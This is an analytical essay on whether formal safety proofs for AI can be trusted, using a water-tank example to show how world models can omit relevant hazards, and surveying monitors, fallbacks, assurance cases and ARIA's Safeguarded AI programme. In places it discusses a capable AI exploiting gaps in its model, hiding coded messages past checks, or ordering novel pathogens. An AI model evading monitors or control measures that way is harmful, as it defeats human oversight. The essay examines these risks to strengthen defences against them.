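Suppose the detailed description of the tank gives its contents in litres, and the level is the number of whole thousands. A tank with 8,400 litres is at level 8. If the valve drains 1,000 litres while 700 flow in, 8,100 litres remain, which is still level 8. The simple model allows a new level of 6, 7 or 8 after draining from level 8, so it includes this result. It includes the actual result for any starting volume if the valve always moves exactly 1,000 litres when it opens and the disturbance is never more than 1,000 litres in either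 direction. The simple model is then a sound abstraction, and the proof shows that the tank never reaches 10,000 litres.

But the description in litres doesn't include frost either, so the real tank can still overflow. If the designer adds the valve's condition to the detailed description, she has to consider a tank with 9,400 litres and a frozen valve. When 700 litres flow in, the tank holds 10,100 litres and is at level 10, but the simple model allows only 7, 8 or 9. The check fails, and she learns about the danger before winter. This is useful, but it happens only because she had already thought of frost, since the check compares the simple model with X and somebody has to choose X.

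The same is true of a method for working out what a self-driving car needs to know. Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, counts a combination of knowledge, observations and possible beliefs as relevant if removing any part of it would make the car do worse. At a pedestrian crossing, the car needs to know whether anyone wants to cross, but not the colour of their shirts. The number of pedestrians matters only if saving time is also a goal and the car might take a detour.

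An algorithm can find relevant combinations of this kind, starting from a world model supplied by the designers. The designers can then certify that clothing doesn't matter within that model. On a real road, though, clothing can matter, because someone in a yellow jacket may be a police officer stopping traffic. Rakow accepts that no world model will match reality, and leaves this problem to later stages of design.

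The most ambitious choice for X is the set of states that fundamental physics allows, which does include ice. Dalrymple and colleagues are optimistic about the physics, which they think is completely accurate in certain domains, but they expect the computation to be immense. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), objected that a safety proof might lose relevance "when physics next gets revised".

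Physics determines what happens to water in the tank's valve at −5 degrees, but not how cold it will be tonight. A proof from physics would still have to assume a range of starting conditions, and the designer could leave cold nights out of it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the general point in a footnote, where they explain that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

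### Dickson's objections

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a detailed critique of these proposals. He argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that no engineered system has a formal guarantee of its physical behaviour. One of his examples was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to check the landing software for internal faults, but had proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cited an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

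Dickson also thought that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To predict precisely what a new virus will do to people, he argued, we would have to simulate a human body over several years. In 2022, simulating one very simple cell for 20 minutes was near the limit of what was possible. We would also lack the data to start such a simulation, since mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes. He expected AI to help with the proofs, but not to help enough with the models until it was too late.

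His last objection was about checking a guarantee. Someone who buys a DNA machine with a valid proof of safety still has to check that her machine matches the one in the proof and has no hidden back doors or manufacturing defects. This is also a doubt about adequacy, because the proof applies to her machine only if the proof's description fits it.

Dickson's demand for a simulated body is too strong. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose narrower guarantees, such as a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A synthesiser can reject the known smallpox sequence without a model of a patient. Dickson's stronger point is that a guarantee about software does not guarantee what happens when the software controls something.

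Most of his objections are about what is feasible in the near term, so better science could weaken them. Frost is a different problem. The designer left it out of her model because she didn't think of it, though she could have added it in a few minutes with no new science and hardly any computing power.

### The argument from isotropy

The strongest case against the adequacy claim combines this point with Fodor's argument. Claiming that a model covers everything relevant to a specification sets a relevance bound, and anyone who offers a guarantee has to certify that bound. They can do so only from what people already know, and a fact from any subject may prove them wrong. If present knowledge leaves open even one way for something outside the model to raise the level above 9, they haven't certified the bound.

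She can add frost to the model and write a new proof, but the new model needs its own adequacy claim, which may be false because of limescale or a bird's nest in the pipe. A world model is like one of Savage's small worlds in that she can't tell from the model itself whether it leaves out something important.

Purely digital systems have the same problem. In the discussion that followed Dickson's critique, one reader asked how anyone could prove that a program will never send an innocent-looking request that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database. The proof would need a description of every system the program might reach, including bugs nobody has found.

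The argument is even stronger if the danger comes from a capable AI. Tegmark and Omohundro want guarantees against AI systems that search for weaknesses, and such a system would look for whatever the designers left out. Frost makes a tank overflow only by accident. In the lottery example, a list of 990 of the 1,000 tickets would almost certainly include the winner, but not if an opponent could read the list before choosing the winning ticket.

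A good track record may be a poor guide to future performance, even without an opponent. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that using powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, and conclude that we should assume conditions will change.

Engineers already have to defend claims of this kind when they argue that they have considered every hazard. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) proposes that a hazard analysis can count as complete if suitably qualified and experienced people have followed appropriate methods. Like Duhem's good sense, that gives us a reason for confidence, but it doesn't rule out a hazard that competent people would miss.

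### Valid proofs and uncertified models

The proof about the tank is valid even if the argument from isotropy succeeds. Its three cases are still correct after the overflow, and would be even if no such tank had ever existed. The model could still be right too. A tank in a heated basement might run for 50 years without anything outside the model affecting its level. The adequacy claim would then have been true all along, even though nobody had certified it.

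Dalrymple and colleagues call the complaint that the world is too complex to model "fully general", because any strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that could be false. A world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers testing, since an operator who tests the tank all summer also assumes that winter will make no difference, and she may never write that assumption down. But the reply doesn't show that the assumptions behind a proof are true.

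A valid proof also helps engineers find out what went wrong. After the overflow, they can skip rechecking the arithmetic and go through the model's assumptions to find the one that failed, which was that the valve moves when the controller signals it.

*Algebraic World Model* (2026) presents a system that works this way. It learns the rules of small puzzle environments by acting in them, then writes the rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It can prove that some goals are impossible to reach, even by sequences of actions it has never tried. Lean guarantees only that the proofs follow from the learned rules, so the system tests the rules themselves through further interaction. In these environments every action has an immediate, visible result. A valve that jams on a few nights a year would be a harder case, because its condition is hidden until somebody needs it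 to move.

Designers can also limit what they claim. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, recommends stating the domain, threats, time period and version for which a safety claim has been tested. For the tank, the designer might say that this version of the controller prevents overflow for a day at a time while the valve is above 3 degrees. She could support that claim well, and operators would know from it to check the thermometer in winter.

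## How defenders of safety proofs answer, and how far each answer reaches (2024–2026)

People who want safety proofs for AI accept that a proof holds only for its model. Nora Ammann, who wrote the 2024 framework with Dalrymple and colleagues, grants this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She and others have given several reasons to think the resulting guarantees can still be worth having.

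We can test each reason on the two accidents at the water tank. The model left out the frost that jammed the valve. Neither the model nor the specification included the cyclist who fell when the drained water froze in the lane.

### Leaving values open

Ammann's main answer is sound overapproximation. For example, a model can set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature instead of predicting it exactly, and a proof that uses only that limit holds for every temperature below it. Dickson had objected that a proof would need detailed data about the starting conditions. Ammann replies that a designer who lacks the data can leave those values unspecified too.

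The same method works for people, at least in principle. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model can include a set of things a person might do, without predicting which one they will do, and that the verifier must then prove safety for each.

Ammann also applies the idea to viruses. Dickson thought we would have to simulate a human body to predict what a new virus will do. Ammann answers that we can show a virus cannot infect anyone just by comparing each protein it makes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and showing that no pair lets the virus in. She admits that we cannot yet do this, and that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Overapproximations normally exclude some safe things in order to exclude all the dangerous ones. Her test could still miss a virus that mutates afterwards, and it would pass one that kills wheat, which could starve people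 without infecting them.

The tank's designer can use the same method to cover a jammed valve. Her equation was new L = L + u + d, where u is the valve and d the disturbance, which was never more than 1. When the controller signals the valve to drain, the equation subtracts 1. If the valve is stuck shut, that unit of water stays in the tank, which has the same effect as an extra unit flowing in. A stuck valve together with an inflow of 1 therefore counts as a disturbance of 2. If she allows d to be as high as 2, her model includes the overflow:

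new L = 9 − 1 + 2 = 10

The widened model covers the jam whatever its cause, so she doesn't need to have thought of frost, limescale or a bird's nest. McCarthy could never finish his list of things that might stop a rowboat, but one can limit their combined effect without listing them. This is the best feature of overapproximation, and it weakens the argument from isotropy wherever someone can defend such a limit.

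But she has also lost her proof, because no controller can keep the level bounded in this model. The controller can lower the level by only 1 at each step, while the disturbance can raise it by 2. Even if the tank starts empty and the controller always drains, the level can reach 10 after ten steps.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic who had attended the framework's drafting workshop, expected this kind of result. He called it "risible" to claim that anyone could produce sound overapproximations tight enough to prove something useful.

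That is too pessimistic for the tank. Suppose the designer assumes that the valve will stick for at most three steps all winter, goes back to assuming disturbances of at most 1, and makes the controller drain at level 5 and above instead of level 8 and above.

- While the valve works, the level never exceeds 6. From level 4 or below, the valve and the disturbance can add at most 2, and from level 5 up, draining cancels any inflow.
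- Each step with a stuck valve can raise this maximum by 1, so the level never exceeds 6 + 3 = 9.

This proof does not specify when or why the valve sticks. It requires her to give up a third of the tank's normal capacity and to make a new assumption about the world, that the valve will stick for no more than three steps. A long frost would make that assumption false.

Hatfield-Dodds's doubt is harder to answer for systems that deal with people. Another reader asked Ammann how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology. If the model allows people to react to a message in any way, some reactions will be harmful, and the verifier will have to reject every message. Ammann does not propose the method for chatbots, because she thinks natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally.

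Leaving values open does not help the cyclist either, because widening d changes only what can happen to the level. The designer could add the lane to her model and leave open what happens there, but then she would also have to add everything else the water might reach. If she left all of that open, the model would allow for harm to someone whether or not she drained the tank, so she could not prove either choice safe.

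Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that nuclear engineers have long used a similar method. The engineers choose a "design basis event", such as the largest credible tsunami, and build the plant to withstand it. A wall that stops the largest wave also stops all the smaller ones, whatever caused them. Bloomfield and Rushby, who specialise in safety-critical systems, concede that deciding what is credible takes judgement. They add that for AI it may be difficult even to list the dimensions along which events can vary. The tsunami that struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011 was more than twice as high as the plant was designed to withstand. Its engineers had at least considered tsunamis, whereas the tank's designer had no variable for temperature.

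### A number for the model's errors

Critics sometimes write as if the only choice were between certainty and a rough estimate. Ammann replies that a proof can also establish a limit on a probability, for example that the chance of overheating is at most 1 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating errors in the model in the same way. Suppose a system provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. Then we should believe that the system will meet the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

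(1 − ε)ⁿ

The chance that the model is right at the first step is at least 1 − ε. If it has been right so far, the chance that it is right at the next step is again at least 1 − ε, so we multiply. For a controller that acts once a second, the formula gives these results:

| | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps (17 minutes) | 0.37 | 0.999 |
| 86,400 steps (one day) | almost 0 | 0.92 |
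| 31.5 million steps (one year) | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The result depends heavily on ε, which the formula does not determine. Dalrymple and colleagues simply suppose that we have reason to believe ε has some particular value.

One possible reason is a good record. If the model has been right for N steps in a row, a standard statistical rule gives us 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below about 3/N. Three million correct steps, or 35 days at one step a second, would support an ε of one in a million. But if those 35 days were in summer, they included no frost, and the formula only works if ε holds on the coldest night as well. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars. A million miles without an intervention suggests less than one failure per million miles, but other drivers may become more aggressive around these cars once they are used to them.

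The designer could instead estimate the chance that she has left something out. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.99 to her model and 0.01 to the possibility that the truth is something else, which philosophers of science call the catch-all hypothesis. She can't revise the 0.01 in the usual way when new evidence comes in, because the catch-all hypothesis makes no definite predictions.

Suppose the tank then runs all summer without a surprise, as her model predicted with certainty. If the missing factor is a badly made valve, there was perhaps a 10 per cent chance of such a quiet summer, and the catch-all's probability falls from 0.01 to about 0.001. If the missing factor is frost, a quiet summer was certain, and the probability stays at 0.01. She therefore can't tell how much the quiet summer should reassure her unless she knows what she left out.

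The philosopher Kyle Stanford, in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), gives a historical reason to expect such gaps. He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though the evidence at the time supported those theories as well as their own. Darwin, for example, supposed that particles from all over a parent's body collect in the reproductive cells. According to Stanford, he never considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. If Darwin could miss this, experts' failure to think of an alternative is weak evidence that none exists.

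Stanford's examples come from fundamental science, and we understand water tanks much better than Darwin understood heredity. For familiar machines we can also count failures, including those from causes nobody had foreseen. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of engineering later reduced the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. Engineers can base estimates on such figures, but no comparable record exists for a new kind of AI system, least of all one that changes its surroundings.

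Adding a second valve can reduce the failure rate. If each valve fails on one night in a thousand and the failures are independent, both fail on one night in a million. But frost can jam both on the same night, so the reduction is smaller than that calculation implies. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers cannot simply assume independence, even when they develop the two components separately.

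An accurate ε does not account for the cyclist's fall either, because ε is the probability that the model is wrong about the level, and the model is right about it on the night she falls.

### Physics and all possible worlds

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much safety they would provide. A Level 4 model comes with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of fundamental physics. At Level 5 there is no world model, and the specification must hold in every possible world.

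A designer who follows Ammann and starts from physics could leave tonight's weather and every other starting condition unspecified. But then her proof has to cover every state physics allows, including a frozen valve, a burst water main and a lorry about to hit the tank. The tank fails in some of these states, so she has to exclude those, and she can do so only by using what she knows about the site.

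Physics is more useful for setting limits. A pipe of a given width and pressure can deliver only so much water in an hour, no matter who opened the tap or why. Such a limit could justify assuming that no more than one unit flows in at each step, but she would still need to know about every pipe that leads into the tank.

Someone might also doubt the physics that a proof assumes. Dalrymple and colleagues would have the specification require that the system never leaves the conditions in which our theories are known to be accurate. Ammann restricts the approach to AI systems that are not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. Ammann's restriction is sensible, but someone has to judge what the AI can't discover.

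At Level 5, the designer can prove from the program's text alone that whenever the level reading is 8 or more, the program signals the valve to drain. Here she does certify a relevance bound, because her claim is only about what the program computes from a given reading, and neither frost nor a burst pipe can change that.

However, the claim does not cover the water, so this proof cannot show that the tank won't overflow or that the lane is safe to ride on. Even the claim that the machine will send the signal depends on its chips working.

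### Monitors and safe fallbacks

A designer who can't be sure that her model is right can still look for errors in it. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend checking the model against observations while the system runs, and disabling the AI if the two don't match. Switching off the AI often isn't enough, since a car on a motorway still has to be driven, so they also want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state.

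Ammann describes one such arrangement, the black-box simplex architecture. An advanced controller, which may be too complicated for anyone to verify, runs the system most of the time, with a simple, cautious controller as backup. A checker looks a couple of steps ahead and switches to the backup before the system reaches a state from which the backup could not recover, so nobody has to prove that the advanced controller is always safe.

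A monitor can detect a failure even if nobody has thought of its cause. Suppose the tank's controller signals the valve to drain whenever the level is 5 or higher. After a signal at level 5, the original model predicts a new level of 3, 4 or 5. If the valve is stuck and one unit flows in, the reading will be 6, and the monitor will raise the alarm while the tank still has room for three more units. The model doesn't need to include frost for this to work. If the controller had waited until level 9 to drain, the first unpredicted reading would have been 10, when the tank was already overflowing.

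The fallback also has to work in the conditions that caused the alarm. A second drain beside the first may have frozen too, but the proof that the cautious controller can recover depends on a model in which the second drain opens.

Some systems need only a few measurements. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that operators can judge the state of a nuclear reactor's core from a few flows, temperatures, pressures and levels of nuclear activity. Like the fielder who watches a single angle, they can ignore many causes because the effects show up in what they measure. But a monitor in the tank cannot detect ice in the lane. The designer could install a camera there, but only if she had thought that someone might fall.

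Guards can also cause harm. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) discuss automatic emergency braking, which new cars in the United States must have by September 2029. They think engineers can provide strong assurance for it within a narrow domain, such as forward collisions on highways at less than 80 miles an hour. Even so, a car may brake hard for an empty cardboard box and be hit from behind. If the guard's specification mentions only the obstacle in front, it leaves out the driver behind, who is then in the same position as the cyclist.

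Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore add an intermediate safety system that detects the box earlier and changes lanes. Its only purpose is to make emergency braking rare. Because the system relies on machine learning, they don't think anyone can give strong assurance that its model of the road is accurate.

Hatfield-Dodds thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but that it would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. Ammann presents it as an extra layer of defence in case the model and the world differ. Monitoring is compatible with a guarantee because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. An engineer can calculate that a bridge will carry its load and still inspect it for rust, because the calculation applies only if the steel is sound.

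Hatfield-Dodds is right about the word "guarantee", though. If we need a monitor to find out whether the model covers what matters, nobody has certified that it does. A researcher working on the approach conceded in the same discussion that "guaranteed" is a misnomer for a method that provides one layer of protection among several.

Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, adds that detecting a change is only part of the task. A self-driving car validated for good visibility has to notice fog and then work out what it means for safe driving. Zou argues that a model built for prediction may not be suitable for this, because it usually doesn't represent the assumptions on which a safety claim depends.

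### Narrower promises

A guarantee is also easier to defend if it promises less. Ammann recommends the approach for scientifically well-understood subjects that chaotic processes don't dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She expects each application to be narrow but thinks many together could cover a lot.

Engineers can also change the world to fit the model. The tank's designer could heat the valve, or add an overflow pipe that drains anything above level 9, much as Shakey's designers kept its rooms bare. But somebody still has to check that the world fits. In 2026, several AI test environments that their operators had believed were isolated turned out not to be.

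When overapproximation makes it impossible to prove a system safe forever, it may still be possible to prove it safe for a limited time. With a disturbance of up to 2, no controller could keep the tank's level bounded forever. But if the level is 5 and the controller drains at every step, the level rises by at most 1 per step. The designer can therefore guarantee that it won't exceed 9 in the next four steps, even if the valve is stuck. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that when such a period ends, the system must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode.

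For ε = 0.001, four steps give a probability of 0.996, compared with 0.37 for 1,000 steps. But 250 four-step periods add up to 1,000 steps, so the overall probability is again 0.37 unless the checks between periods catch the errors. A person who looks at the valve every four steps might well notice that it has frozen. She is less likely to notice ice in the lane, which can also outlast the period the guarantee covered.

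Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the framework, defends an even simpler restriction for DNA synthesis. He told critics that he and Tegmark meant a machine limited to a list of sequences drawn up by a biosafety board, not one that works out which sequences are safe. The proof would show only that the machine never makes anything off the list. This is much easier to prove, and it would stop a rogue AI from ordering something new.

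It leaves the judgement of relevance to the board. The proof holds whether the list is good or bad, and approving items one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. A hospital may approve two drugs that are safe separately but dangerous together. The astronomer's two facts about algae raised the same difficulty.

Some critics worry that a very capable AI could hide something harmful, such as a coded message, in a solution that passes every check. To prevent this, Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. If several solutions are acceptable, the designers can limit their number. Choosing one of 1,024 equally good railway timetables, for example, conveys at most 10 bits.

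This covers hidden messages that nobody has thought of, because it limits the amount of information instead of listing what the information might be. But the calculation assumes that the AI can affect things only through its answer. If it can also choose when to reply, the delay can carry information too. The limit also does not make the correct answer harmless. The cheapest way to keep the tank below level 10 might be unique and still send the water into the lane.

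### Putting the assumptions on paper

Every safety method relies on assumptions, and defenders value a world model because it makes those assumptions explicit. Dalrymple and colleagues add that regulators and the public can then challenge them. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be seriously dangerous, it must be possible to build sufficiently accurate world models.

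That inference fails because an attacker needs a model of only one harmful plan, just as a burglar needs to know about only one unlocked window, while a defender needs a model that covers every harmful plan. An AI could have an accurate model of one such plan even if nobody had a model that covered them all.

The claim about explicitness is only partly true, because making a model explicit exposes the assumptions written in it but helps less with those its author doesn't know she has made. The tank's equation includes the assumption that the disturbance never exceeds 1, so a plumber who reads it can object. But it leaves out the assumption that the valve always moves when the controller signals.

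Bloomfield and Rushby offer evidence from aviation about which part of the work is most likely to fail. They divide safety engineering into eight steps and find that the framework addresses three: describing the environment, stating the safety requirements and verifying that the system meets them. It does not explicitly include hazard analysis, in which engineers look for ways the system could cause harm, or requirements validation, in which they check that the requirements cover all those hazards.

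According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification, although the industry uses very little formal proof. Investigators have traced all the failures to requirements validation, sometimes together with earlier steps. They cite the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example, because the engineers had not dealt with the possibility of a false reading from a single sensor, which measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air.

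This strongly supports the view that adequacy is the weak point, though the evidence comes from an industry that already verifies its software well. Bloomfield and Rushby think verification is also difficult for AI, because nobody understands in detail how a trained network works. Better proofs could therefore help more with AI than with aircraft. But they would not have led the tank's designer to ask what happens in winter, which is a question for hazard analysis.

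Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to bring all this together in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They say a case should be accepted only if it is indefeasible, meaning that "no credible new information would change the judgement". Elsewhere in the same paper they put it differently, requiring that "we cannot conceive of any new information" that would change it.

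The second wording is weaker than certification. To certify a relevance bound, we have to show that our knowledge excludes every way in which something outside the bound could matter, whereas the test of conceivability requires us to answer only the possibilities that have occurred to us. In July the designer knew that water freezes, so her knowledge did not exclude a frozen valve, but she hadn't thought of it and could have passed the test honestly. The first wording avoids this problem, but somebody then has to judge what information would be credible.

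The test is a much better rule for when to stop looking than a timer, because it requires people to look hard first. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which introduced the method, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that engineers search for and record "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the argument. This is meant to counter confirmation bias, our tendency to notice what supports a conclusion we already hold. If a colleague objects that the valve could freeze, the designer has to refute the objection, perhaps by heating the valve, or accept freezing as a remaining risk.

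*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes how a developer may have to reclassify an unanswered defeater as a residual doubt and then decide separately whether the risk is acceptable. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes writing down the assumptions behind each decision to dismiss a defeater. For example, if the designer dismissed frost because the building is heated, a later owner who turns off the heating can see that she must consider frost again. The method can also help the cyclist, because a reviewer is free to object to the specification itself, but only if the reviewer thinks of the lane.

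### What ARIA's programme has tried

In the same discussion, Hatfield-Dodds called the whole approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Others thought this unfair because the framework was less than a year old and several projects had only just received funding.

Much of that money came from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million. Dalrymple designed the programme. Its first plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that would verify each action before letting it through.

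The plan has changed a good deal since then. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says the agency cancelled a competition for machine-learning teams shortly before applications closed. He had expected to choose no winner, because ordinary AI models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the abilities he wanted to pay for. Ammann, who has since succeeded him as director, reports in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that the £18 million set aside for that work went into tools for writing and checking formal models, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

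According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical processes. Existing projects of this kind continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry before modelling it. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, and ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

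ARIA attributes this change to the speed of AI progress and not to any failure of world models, so critics can't cite it as evidence for their view. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. But the change postpones the test that matters most for relevance. In software, the text of a program already provides much of the model, so there is less that a designer could leave out than in a power grid or a hospital.

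The best existing demonstration is also in software. In an American military research programme called HACMS, engineers built formally verified components into real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. The components withstood sustained attack by a team of testers. Such attackers can test the adequacy claim as well as the code, because they look for whatever the proof left out, although they too may overlook something. ARIA's 2026 funding includes adversarial evaluation of this kind.

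In her new plan, Ammann also expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and "surrounding assumptions", which people will have to examine carefully. She wants tools that help them find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Such a tool might well flag frost to the tank's designer, since a language model trained on engineers' reports will have been trained on many accounts of frozen valves. It might even flag the question of where the drained water goes. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and ARIA's current quarterly round of proposals for further projects closes on 31 October 2026.
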